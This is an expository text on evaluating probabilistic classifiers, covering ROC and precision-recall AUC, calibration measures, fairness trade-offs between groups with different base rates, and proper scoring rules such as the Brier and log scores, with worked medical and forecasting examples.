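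The extra weight can also favour one group of people over another. If events are more common in one group, its members tend to fill the top of the ranking, where improvements raise the precision-recall area most. McDermott and colleagues prove that, as the other group's base rate approaches zero, the correction that raises this area most will almost certainly be within the group with more events. The proof assumes that the system's probabilities are exactly right for the group with fewer events.

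They then simulated groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, starting from an AUC of about 0.85. In one version, they repeatedly picked the best of 15 random reshufflings of the scores. Picking by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while picking by precision-recall area improved the ranking in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but the bias grew as the base rates diverged. That trend rests on only eight combinations of dataset and attribute (sex or race), so the theorem and simulations are stronger evidence that the bias can occur than that it is usually large.

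McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area for tasks such as choosing a few molecules for expensive drug tests, where only the top of the list matters and fairness between groups is not a concern. They recommend the AUC for cancer screening, where missing a case can do serious harm. The AUC is the better of the two for screening, but it gives no extra weight to cancers with low scores, which a screening programme is most likely to miss.

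They also found 424 papers claiming that the area under the precision-recall curve is better for rare events. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

#### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (2026) still makes this claim. Imani, Joudaki and colleagues compared measures on three datasets with base rates below 3% and found that weak systems could still have high AUCs. They wrongly explain this by saying that comparisons between pairs of non-events overwhelm the AUC. The AUC compares only events with non-events, as their own formula shows. They also write that nearly any reasonable system gets an AUC of 0.90 to 0.99 when events are very rare, but the microRNA tools had AUCs from 0.71 to 0.89 at a base rate of 0.8%.

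They have a stronger case when they warn that small differences between high AUCs can hide large practical differences. In the table of normal distributions above, raising the AUC from 0.96 to 0.99 more than doubles the share of events caught at a 0.1% false positive rate. However, one of the two measures they prefer to AUC, the Matthews correlation, has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

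Some of the evidence against the AUC reflects the choice of threshold. In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 17,018 hospital patients with COVID-19 would need dialysis or similar treatment. The AUC was 0.928, but the model found only 37% of the patients who did, and only 54% of its alarms were correct. Both percentages come from a threshold of 0.5, although only 9.5% of patients needed the treatment. A lower threshold would have found more of them but also raised more false alarms, without changing the AUC. Still, the study shows that a reader given only the AUC could not have guessed how the model would perform at 0.5.

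Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, raise a different objection to the AUC, which also applies to common events. The AUC covers every threshold, including ones that no doctor would use. They would measure performance only over the relevant range, for example with a *partial AUC*, the area under one part of the ROC curve. Richardson and colleagues also suggest this, using false positive rates up to 10%. In that range, Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulated systems have average sensitivities of 45% and 18%, so they are easy to tell apart. Van Calster and colleagues reject the partial AUC because the acceptable error rate depends on the base rate and the costs of errors, so a fixed limit such as 10% has no basis in the decision being made. They would use the full AUC to assess ranking and evaluate decisions separately.

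They argue that the AUC measures something narrower than its critics want, but is not misleading. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of their paper, lists the AUC as essential alongside a calibration plot, a plot of the probabilities given to events and non-events, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which weighs true alarms against false ones. Their position is the most convincing in the dispute because, although the critics have shown that people misread the AUC, replacing it with the precision-recall area would introduce a different weighting that few users have chosen deliberately.

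### What an AUC claim supports

A system can have a high AUC and still raise mostly false alarms when abnormal cases are rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition among 11 teams whose systems looked for early signs of cancer in images of the oesophagus. The organisers ranked the systems by the share of alarms that were right at a threshold catching 90% of the abnormal images, with one abnormal image for every 100 normal ones. The winning system had an AUC of 0.92 on the full test set, but only about 3.5% of its alarms were right at that threshold and ratio, or roughly 28 false alarms for each true one.

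The winner also had the higher AUC, but the runner-up had the larger precision-recall area, as one would expect from McDermott and colleagues' theorem when a task demands high sensitivity. But the two systems' AUCs differed by only 0.3%, while the shares of their alarms that were right differed by 17%. The lead was also unstable, since the winner came first in only about 60% of resampled tests on either measure.

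For cases like those in the test, an AUC of 0.92 means that the system scores a case where the event occurs above one where it does not in 92% of such pairs. This does not make the system "92% accurate", because the AUC is a share of pairs, while users judge cases one at a time. The AUC can also be used to compare systems tested on the same cases, most safely when one system's ROC curve lies above the other's throughout. If the curves cross, the better system depends on the threshold. A small test with few events may not be enough to establish even which system ranks cases better.

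No AUC is high enough to show that a system is useful, because usefulness depends on what people do with the alarms. If a false alarm in the oesophagus takes a doctor a few seconds to recheck, 28 of them may be acceptable for each early cancer found. If each false alarm leads to a biopsy, 28 may be too many. Even a system with an AUC of 0.65 might help a food inspectorate that can visit only a tenth of restaurants. If serious violations are rare and scores follow the normal distributions assumed above, inspecting the highest-scoring tenth would find about 2.3 times as many serious violations as inspecting a random tenth.

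## Calibration: whether stated probabilities match what happens

Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores, but many users also rely on their size. A doctor who tells a patient that her risk is 30% assumes that about 30 in 100 such patients have the disease. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A system is calibrated if, for every probability *p* that it states:

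P(event | stated probability = *p*) = *p*

A system can have good calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Where the base rate is 1%, a system that assigns every case a probability of 1% is calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and its probabilities don't help anyone choose which cases to examine. A system that assigns 0.2% to every event and 0.1% to every non-event has an AUC of 1, but its probabilities are far too low on average.

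Poor calibration can matter more than a small difference in AUC. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million patients in the UK. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2 one of 0.771, so they ranked patients about equally well. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2, which was well calibrated, would select 110. Yet calibration is the measure most often missing from studies of machine-learning models in medicine, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery.

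### Four levels of calibration

Statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. *Mean calibration* requires only that the average stated probability equals the base rate. The usual check is the observed-to-expected ratio, which divides the number of events by the sum of the stated probabilities. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the stated probabilities for the 894 women added up to about 353, but 434 had cancer. The ratio is 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29), or 23% more cancers than predicted.

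*Weak calibration* also requires the right spread. To check it, analysts fit an equation to the outcomes:

log-odds of the event = *α* + *β* × log-odds of the stated probability

The *calibration slope* is *β*, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, which often happens when a model has been fitted to noise in its training data. With a slope of 0.63 and *α* at zero, events given a 90% probability would happen 80% of the time, and events given 10% would happen 20% of the time. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its probabilities was about right. The *calibration intercept* is the value of *α* when *β* is fixed at 1. ADNEX's intercept was 0.81, so the actual odds of cancer were typically about 2.2 times the predicted odds.

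The definition at the start of this section is called *moderate calibration*, and analysts check it with a *reliability diagram*, or calibration plot. They sort the cases by stated probability, usually into ten groups of equal size, and plot how often the event happened in each group against the group's average probability. They can also draw a smooth curve through the individual cases instead. A calibrated system follows the diagonal. ADNEX's curve ran almost entirely above it, so the model underestimated the risk of cancer at nearly every level. The diagram can also reveal faults that the slope and intercept miss, such as a curve that bends above the diagonal and then below it.

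*Strong calibration* requires correct probabilities for every combination of the inputs, which no real model achieves. A system that gives everyone the base rate is moderately calibrated but falls far short of strong calibration, because it gives the same probability to patients whose risks differ. Separate reliability diagrams for subgroups, such as those Van Calster and colleagues drew for ADNEX by menopausal status, are a partial check.

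### What recalibration did to ADNEX

Van Calster and colleagues then *recalibrated* ADNEX. They fitted the equation above to the 894 women and replaced each stated probability with the equation's estimate.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
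| Sensitivity at the 10% threshold | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 71.6% | 61.4% |
| Negative predictive value | 93.7% | 96.5% |
| Percentage correct | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.9% | 70.0% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.63 | 0.48 |

The AUC stayed the same because recalibration kept the women in the same order. The equation was fitted to the same women, so the ratio and slope had to reach 1, and only testing on new patients could show how well the correction works. The Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities are from the outcomes, improved.

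Recalibration improved the probabilities but worsened the last four measures in the table. It moved many probabilities past 10%, so the model detected 13 more cancers and raised 105 more false alarms, about eight for each extra cancer. Doctors who choose a 10% threshold accept up to nine false alarms per cancer detected, so by their standard this was a slight improvement. None of the four measures takes that standard into account, and a developer who relied on any of them would have kept the worse probabilities.

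### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers often reduce the reliability diagram to one number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Analysts sort the cases into bins by stated probability and calculate:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |share of events in bin − average stated probability in bin|

Before recalibration, ADNEX had an ECE of 0.091. This almost equals the 9-point gap between the base rate (48.5%) and the average stated probability (39.5%), because nearly all of its errors were underestimates.

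The ECE depends on how cases are grouped into bins. Suppose a system gives a probability of 40% to each of 100 cases, and the event happens in 60 of them. It gives 60% to each of another 100, and the event happens in 40. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.20. With one bin for both, the average probability and the share of events are both 50%, so the ECE is zero. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a classifier to predict the outcome from the stated probabilities.

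Chance also inflates the ECE in small tests. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system's cases fall evenly into ten bins, with probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. With 100 cases, its ECE would average about 0.10, because the ten cases in each bin rarely contain exactly the expected share of events. With 10,000 cases, it would average about 0.01. The estimate can also be too low, because too few bins can hide errors, as in the earlier example. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test.

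The recalibrated ADNEX may show this upward bias. Its ECE was 0.017, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.019 to 0.050, excluded that estimate. Van Calster and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing new samples from the same women. Each draw adds noise, which mostly raises the ECE when the true error is close to zero.

When events are rare, the ECE can also be low despite large errors in the cases that matter most. Suppose a system correctly assigns a 0.5% risk to 9,900 cases but assigns 40% to 100 cases whose true risk is 20%. Its ECE is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, even though the stated probability is twice the true risk for every case on which anyone is likely to act. The observed-to-expected ratio shows the error more clearly, because the system predicts 89.5 events and 69.5 occur, a ratio of 0.78.

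Better estimators solve only some of these problems. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that no method can reliably estimate the squared version of the ECE for every possible system, however large the test. If a system never states the same probability twice, the test contains only one outcome for each probability, which is too few to show how often the event happens at that probability. Every method therefore has to assume that cases with similar stated probabilities have similar risks.

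Their own method relies on that assumption but doesn't use bins. It sorts the cases by stated probability, subtracts each probability from the outcome (1 or 0), and multiplies each difference by the next case's difference. For a calibrated system, the products average zero, because neighbouring errors are unrelated. If the system overstates the risk in some range, neighbouring errors there tend to both be negative, so the products are positive on average. But the method still averages over all cases, so in the example with 100 high-risk cases, the squared error is 0.01 × 0.20² = 0.0004, which also looks harmless.

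Medical papers often report the Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead, which summarizes the gaps between expected and observed events in a single *p*-value. The test can miss serious errors in a small sample and flag trivial ones as significant in a very large one. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, compared more than 20 alternatives in simulations and found several with more statistical power. But in real data on low birth weight, a model that left out interactions between risk factors passed nearly every test. Only sensitive tests combined with a reliability diagram exposed the fault. A reliability diagram with confidence intervals is better evidence than a *p*-value or an ECE because it shows where the probabilities are wrong and in which direction.

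### Why balanced training data inflate probabilities

Developers often balance their training data when events are rare. They duplicate events (random oversampling), discard non-events (random undersampling) or create artificial events by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE). The model then learns from data in which half the cases are events, and its probabilities fit that base rate instead of the real one.

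In the simplest case, balancing multiplies the odds of every case by the number of non-events per event in the original data. At a base rate of 1%, that number is 99. A case with a true risk of 1% has odds of 1:99, which become 1:1, so the model outputs a probability of 50%. For a true risk of 10%, it outputs 92%.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested all three methods on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. The typical AUC fell by between 0.002 and 0.01, and the Brier score worsened by between 0.029 and 0.080. In one dataset, a model for undiagnosed diabetes had an AUC of 0.83 whether it trained on the original data or on data with duplicated events, but duplication raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. Predicting the 4% base rate for everyone would have scored about 0.04.

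If balancing only multiplies the odds, the calibration intercept should be minus the natural logarithm of the number of non-events per event. The next table compares this prediction with some of the study's results.

| Outcome | Base rate | Predicted intercept | After discarding non-events | After duplicating events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 |
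| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 |

The prediction is close in every row except the last, where duplication caused a different problem by lowering the slope to 0.66, perhaps because a flexible model can memorise patients that appear many times in its training data. Where the prediction holds, dividing the odds by the same factor would repair most of the harm. But Andersen and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which standard recalibration could not fully repair models trained on balanced data.

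Balancing improved the ranking in one case, a model for low blood sugar in intensive care. Discarding non-events raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. The study tested balancing only with equal numbers of events and non-events, so milder balancing may do less harm. Developers usually balance data to catch more events, and lowering the threshold does that without distorting the probabilities. When balancing only multiplies the odds, a threshold of 50% on the balanced model flags the same cases as a threshold at the base rate on a model trained on the unbalanced data.

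### When the base rate changes

A model can lose its calibration in the same way when it is used in a place with a different base rate. Suppose a clinic where 5% of patients have a disease adopts a model built in a university hospital where 20% have it. The odds of disease are 1:4 in the hospital and 1:19 in the clinic, so the clinic should multiply the odds of every prediction by 4/19, or 0.21. A stated probability of 40% then becomes 12%.

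This correction assumes that patients with the disease look the same in both places, as do patients without it, which may not be true. In their 2019 article, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease built on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. The model overestimated the risk in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, even though the disease was more common there, affecting 44% of 4,888 patients. Correcting for the base rate would have raised the probabilities and made them worse.

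Local outcomes are therefore a better guide than the base rate alone. With a modest number of outcomes, a hospital can adjust the intercept, and with more it can also adjust the slope or refit the whole model, as researchers did in Innsbruck. The hospital also has to keep checking calibration because patients and treatments change.

The same problem affects language models that state how confident they are in an answer. The event being predicted is that the answer is right, so the base rate depends on how hard the questions are. A model whose stated confidence is always 90% is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if it gets 90% of them right, but has an ECE of 0.30 on a harder set where it gets 60% right. Even on the easier set, its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Anyone claiming that a language model is well calibrated therefore needs to name the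 questions and report how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Equal accuracy across groups

Vendors sometimes claim that a system is equally accurate for different groups of people. If the groups have different base rates, an imperfect system cannot be equal on every measure. As before, true alarms make up *b × Se* of a group's cases, where *b* is its base rate and *Se* the sensitivity. Write *PPV* for the positive predictive value. There are (1 − *PPV*) / *PPV* false alarms for each true one, and non-events make up 1 − *b* of the cases. Dividing false alarms by non-events gives:

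false positive rate = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *PPV*) / *PPV*] × *Se*

If two groups have the same predictive value and sensitivity, the one with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The next table uses a predictive value of 60% and a sensitivity of 70% for two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events | 500 | 200 |
| True alarms | 350 | 140 |
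| False alarms | 233 | 93 |
| Non-events | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 12% |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If predictive value and sensitivity were the same for both groups, these base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The rest of the gap reflects COMPAS's higher sensitivity for black defendants,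 meaning that it missed fewer of those who reoffended.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for probabilities. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for cases where the event happens, and the same average score in both groups for cases where it doesn't. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

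To see why, suppose that events have an average score of *x* and non-events an average score of *y* in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals its base rate *b*, so *b* = *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y*, or *b*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *b*)*y*. If *x* is below 1, then *b* / (1 − *b*) = *y* / (1 − *x*), which is the same for both groups, so their base rates are equal. If *x* is 1, then *y* must be 0, and prediction is perfect. This argument uses only mean calibration in each group, so the result still holds if the first condition is relaxed to that. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

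Better prediction does reduce the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider systems that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They prove that a weighted sum of the differences between groups, in calibration and in the average scores of events and non-events, equals:

Brier score × (group's share of events − group's share of non-events)

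In the COMPAS data, the difference in brackets is about 0.12. Halving the Brier score would halve the total, but an adjustment that leaves the score unchanged only moves unfairness from one measure to another. Differences in opposite directions can cancel out in this sum, so the total can be small even when individual differences are large.

#### Which equality matters

Mathematics alone does not determine which measure should be equal across groups. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, a law review article, argues for equalizing error rates. It reasons that equal predictive accuracy ensures a score means the same thing for each group, but that this concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues instead that equal false positive rates do not indicate anything about fairness.

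Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates can mislead because they depend on how risk varies within each group. Suppose the police begin arresting many more people from one group who pose almost no risk. The system would rate nearly all of them as low risk, and the group's false positive rate would fall, even though the system treated nobody better than before. To equalise the rates, a court would often have to set a different risk threshold for each group, which would mean detaining some people while releasing others with the same risk.

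Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that calibration is a weak safeguard against discrimination. A bank could ignore income and credit history and give everyone in a neighbourhood the same estimated risk of default. If black and white applicants within each neighbourhood default equally often, these scores are calibrated for both groups. Yet the bank could use them to refuse reliable black borrowers who live in high-risk areas. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer using the most accurate estimate of each person's risk and applying one threshold to everybody.

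Other researchers choose the measure to suit the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) explores scores that are calibrated within each group and still lead a rational decision-maker to equal error rates across groups. The drawbacks are that predictive values differ between groups and some decisions are worse than the available information allows.

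Corbett-Davies and Goel argue persuasively that a gap in false positive rates does not by itself prove that a system is biased. The gap still matters to people in the group with the higher rate, particularly when being flagged means detention. An auditor can use Chouldechova's identity to work out how much of the gap comes from base rates and how much from differences in sensitivity or predictive value.

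The recorded base rates may be wrong. Courts usually know who was arrested again, but not who committed another crime. Suppose 30% of each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 18% and 12%. A system calibrated to arrests would pass a calibration test in both groups while giving the first group an average score one and a half times as high as the second's.

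## Proper scoring rules: scores that reward the true estimate

People who compare systems often want a single score that covers both discrimination and calibration. Many such scores are seriously flawed because a system can improve its score by stating a false probability. A *scoring rule* assigns a number to each stated probability based on the outcome, and lower numbers usually mean better forecasts. The rule is *proper* if no stated probability has a better expected score than the true one, and *strictly proper* if every other probability has a worse expected score.

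The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over all cases. Suppose the true probability of an event is *p* and the system states *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − *q*)². Otherwise the score is *q*². The expected score is therefore:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

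The last term does not depend on *q*. The term before it is zero if *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Forecasting *q* when the true probability is *p* worsens the expected score by (*q* − *p*)². If the true probability is 30%, a forecast of 30% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 0% scores 0.30.

Without the square, the score no longer rewards the true estimate. If the true chance is *p* and the stated chance is *q*, the expected absolute error is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, or *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*. When the true chance is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected error of 0.42, while stating 0% gives 0.30. Tuning a system to minimise absolute error would therefore push every probability below 50% to 0% and every probability above 50% to 100%.

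Percentage correct has a similar problem. With a threshold of 50%, a system that gives a probability of 1% gets the same credit as one that gives 49%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises against using it as the main measure for yes-or-no questions about world events. With other thresholds, percentage correct can reward false estimates. At ADNEX's 10% threshold, women with a 30% risk of cancer trigger an alarm, which is wrong for 70% of them. If the model understated their risk as 5%, it would raise no alarm and be right for 70% of them.

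This is why recalibrating ADNEX lowered its percentage correct while making its probabilities better. Van Calster and colleagues report that every strictly proper measure improved. Mean absolute error improved too, but it is improper, so it does not reliably improve when the probabilities do.

### The logarithmic score

The other common strictly proper rule is the *logarithmic score*, or log loss. It equals −ln *q* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. The slope of its expected value is (*q* − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)], which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so the expected score is lowest when *q* equals the true probability *p*.

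The two rules differ most in how they treat false certainty. The next table shows the scores for an event that happens.

| Probability stated | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If an event happens after a system gave it a 0% chance, the system's average log score is infinite, however good its other forecasts were. The Brier score is almost the same for forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, although the second probability is a tenth of the first.

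The log score's heavy penalty for confident wrong forecasts becomes a problem when the recorded outcomes contain mistakes. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an automated search tool decides how forecasting questions turned out. Suppose such a tool records the wrong answer for 2% of questions. An event with a true chance of 0.1% then has a 2.1% chance of being recorded as having happened. Forecasting the true 0.1% instead of 2.1% worsens the average log score by 0.044, but the average Brier score by only 0.0004. Both rules therefore reward forecasting what will be recorded rather than what will happen, and the log score does so much more strongly.

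### Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score alone doesn't show whether a system's errors come from poor calibration or poor discrimination. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, who also wrote the history of Finley's tornado forecasts, showed how to separate the two. Take 100 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events | Observed frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% |

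The base rate is 18%. Murphy's formula is:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- *Reliability* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Here it is 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.10)² + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.50)² = 0.002. Despite the name, lower is better, and zero means perfect calibration.
- *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the base rate: 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.18)² + 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.18)² = 0.0256. Higher is better, because it means that the forecasts separate risky cases from safe ones.
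- *Uncertainty* is the base rate times one minus the base rate: 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476. It depends only on the outcomes.

The Brier score is therefore 0.002 − 0.0256 + 0.1476 = 0.124. Someone who stated 18% every time would have perfect reliability and no resolution, and would score 0.1476. The *skill score* expresses the improvement over that baseline as a share of the improvement that was possible:

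skill = 1 − 0.124 / 0.1476 = 16%

Restating the 60% forecasts as 50% would remove the reliability term and raise skill to 17%. Nearly all the remaining improvement would have to come from telling cases apart better, which recalibration can't do.

The decomposition also explains why the best-calibrated forecast may not be the best forecast. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster looks worse on a reliability diagram, because one in five front-runners won, not one in ten. But the second forecaster has the lower Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (a skill of 14%), because the gain in resolution outweighs the loss in reliability.

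With real systems, the terms depend on how analysts group the forecasts, as the expected calibration error does.

Resolution measures discrimination, as the AUC does, but the two can rank systems differently. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, prefer Murphy's terms for choosing between models. They prove that the Gini score, which is closely related to the AUC, weights errors differently depending on the model under test, so it scores two models by different standards. This is a good reason not to choose a model by AUC alone, but the AUC can still describe how well one system ranks cases.

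### Small scores for rare events

Uncertainty shrinks as events become rarer, so the Brier score shrinks too, whether or not the system has any skill.

| Base rate | Brier score for always stating the base rate | Brier score for always stating 0% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |

(The preprint by Van Calster and colleagues gives 0.09 as the no-skill score for a base rate of 1%, but that is the value for 10%.)

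*ITU-DESC* (Kavaklı and Tek, 2026) is a study of dementia risk among about 500,000 people in the UK, 2.27% of whom developed dementia. A model that gave every participant a risk of 2.27% would have a Brier score of 0.022. A vendor could present this as near-perfect accuracy, although the model would not identify who was at higher risk.

Models with similar Brier scores can have very different skill scores if their base rates differ. Before recalibration, ADNEX had a Brier score of 0.133 in a test with a base rate of 49%, so its skill score was about 47%. The previous section's model for undiagnosed diabetes had a Brier score of 0.162 when trained on duplicated events, but the base rate was 4%, so its skill score was about −320%.

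The Brier score also barely penalizes errors in very small probabilities. Stating 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds an expected penalty of about 0.00008, which is less than 1% of the no-skill score at that base rate. Under the log score, the same error adds 0.014, or 25% of the no-skill score of 0.056. A hospital that relied on the 0.1% figure would plan for 10 deaths among 10,000 patients and see about 100. The log score is therefore more informative for rare disasters, provided the records are accurate.

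### What critics of the Brier score conclude

Some researchers want to replace the Brier score, or at least stop using it alone. Krikella and Dubin (2026), in *A General Mixture Loss Function to Optimize a Personalized Predictive Model*, cite earlier work showing that it can favour a poorly calibrated model with good discrimination over a better-calibrated model with average discrimination. They conclude that analysts should assess calibration and discrimination separately, and propose a measure that lets users choose how much weight to give each.

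Murphy's terms show how this happens. Suppose one model has a reliability of 0.01 and a resolution of 0.05, while another has a reliability of zero and a resolution of 0.03. The first model's Brier score is lower by 0.01, despite its worse calibration. If the buyer has enough local data to recalibrate it, the first model is the right choice, and its advantage will grow to 0.02. If the buyer has to use the probabilities as they are, the right choice depends on which probabilities are miscalibrated. The critics are right that a buyer needs to see both terms, but these can be reported alongside the Brier score instead of replacing it.

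A second objection concerns tests that mix easy and hard questions. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the even questions, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another knows nothing about the rare events but improves the score on the even questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster wins, because even perfect forecasts of the rare events could save only 0.0475 per question. The log score narrows the gap. If the second forecaster is calibrated and states 82% or 18% on each of the even questions, the savings per question are about 0.20 for the first forecaster and 0.22 for the second. (Some forecasting benchmarks adjust scores for the difficulty of each question.)

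Both objections concern how a score weighs different errors, and the weights have an exact interpretation. Suppose each user acts when the stated probability reaches a threshold *t*, and loses *t* from a false alarm and 1 − *t* from a miss. If the event happens after the system stated *q*, users with thresholds above *q* miss it, and the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is (1 − *q*)²/2. If it doesn't happen, users with thresholds up to *q* have a false alarm, and the average loss is *q*²/2. The Brier score is exactly twice this average loss.

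The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds equally. For ADNEX, clinicians proposed thresholds between 5% and 40%, so most of the range that contributes to the score is irrelevant to their decisions. The log score penalises errors at each threshold in the same way but weights each threshold by 1 / [*t*(1 − *t*)], which emphasises thresholds near 0 and 1. As Delong and Wüthrich explain, any proper score corresponds to some set of weights. A system that does at least as well as its rival at every threshold will therefore do at least as well under every proper score.

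Proper scores can rank two systems differently when neither is better on all cases. Suppose half of all cases have a true risk of 1% and half a true risk of 50%. System A states 0.1% and 50%, while system B states 1% and 55%. A does better on the Brier score, where its errors add an average penalty of 0.00004, compared with 0.00125 for B. B does better on the log score, where its errors add 0.0025, compared with 0.0070 for A.

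Van Calster and colleagues defend the Brier score and similar scores for comparing models on the same data, but concede that their values have no intuitive meaning. They don't include these scores among the measures that every medical study should report, and they use separate measures for the quality of decisions. This separation is reasonable, because a strictly proper score is a good way to choose between sets of probabilities, but a surgeon can't tell from a Brier score of 0.12 whether to use the model.

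### The forecaster's dilemma

A proper score no longer guarantees that the true estimate scores best if evaluators choose which cases to score after seeing the outcomes. For example, after a disaster, people ask who predicted it. If only disasters count, the expected Brier score is just *p*(1 − *q*)², where *p* is the forecaster's true estimate and *q* is the stated probability. The best strategy is then to state 100% every time, and the same is true under the log score.

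*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) names this problem and illustrates it with a simulation. Three forecasters predict a quantity that follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One makes the best possible use of partial information. Another, the "extremist", has the same information but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The third always forecasts the average.

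| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best use of the information | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is about ten times worse than the best forecaster overall but wins if only the highest outcomes count.

Selecting cases by outcome also makes good forecasts look too moderate. In the simulation, when the outcome was 2, the best forecast averaged about 0.67, because extreme outcomes are partly due to unpredictable chance. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that evaluators who look only at such cases may wrongly dismiss calibrated forecasts as having little value.

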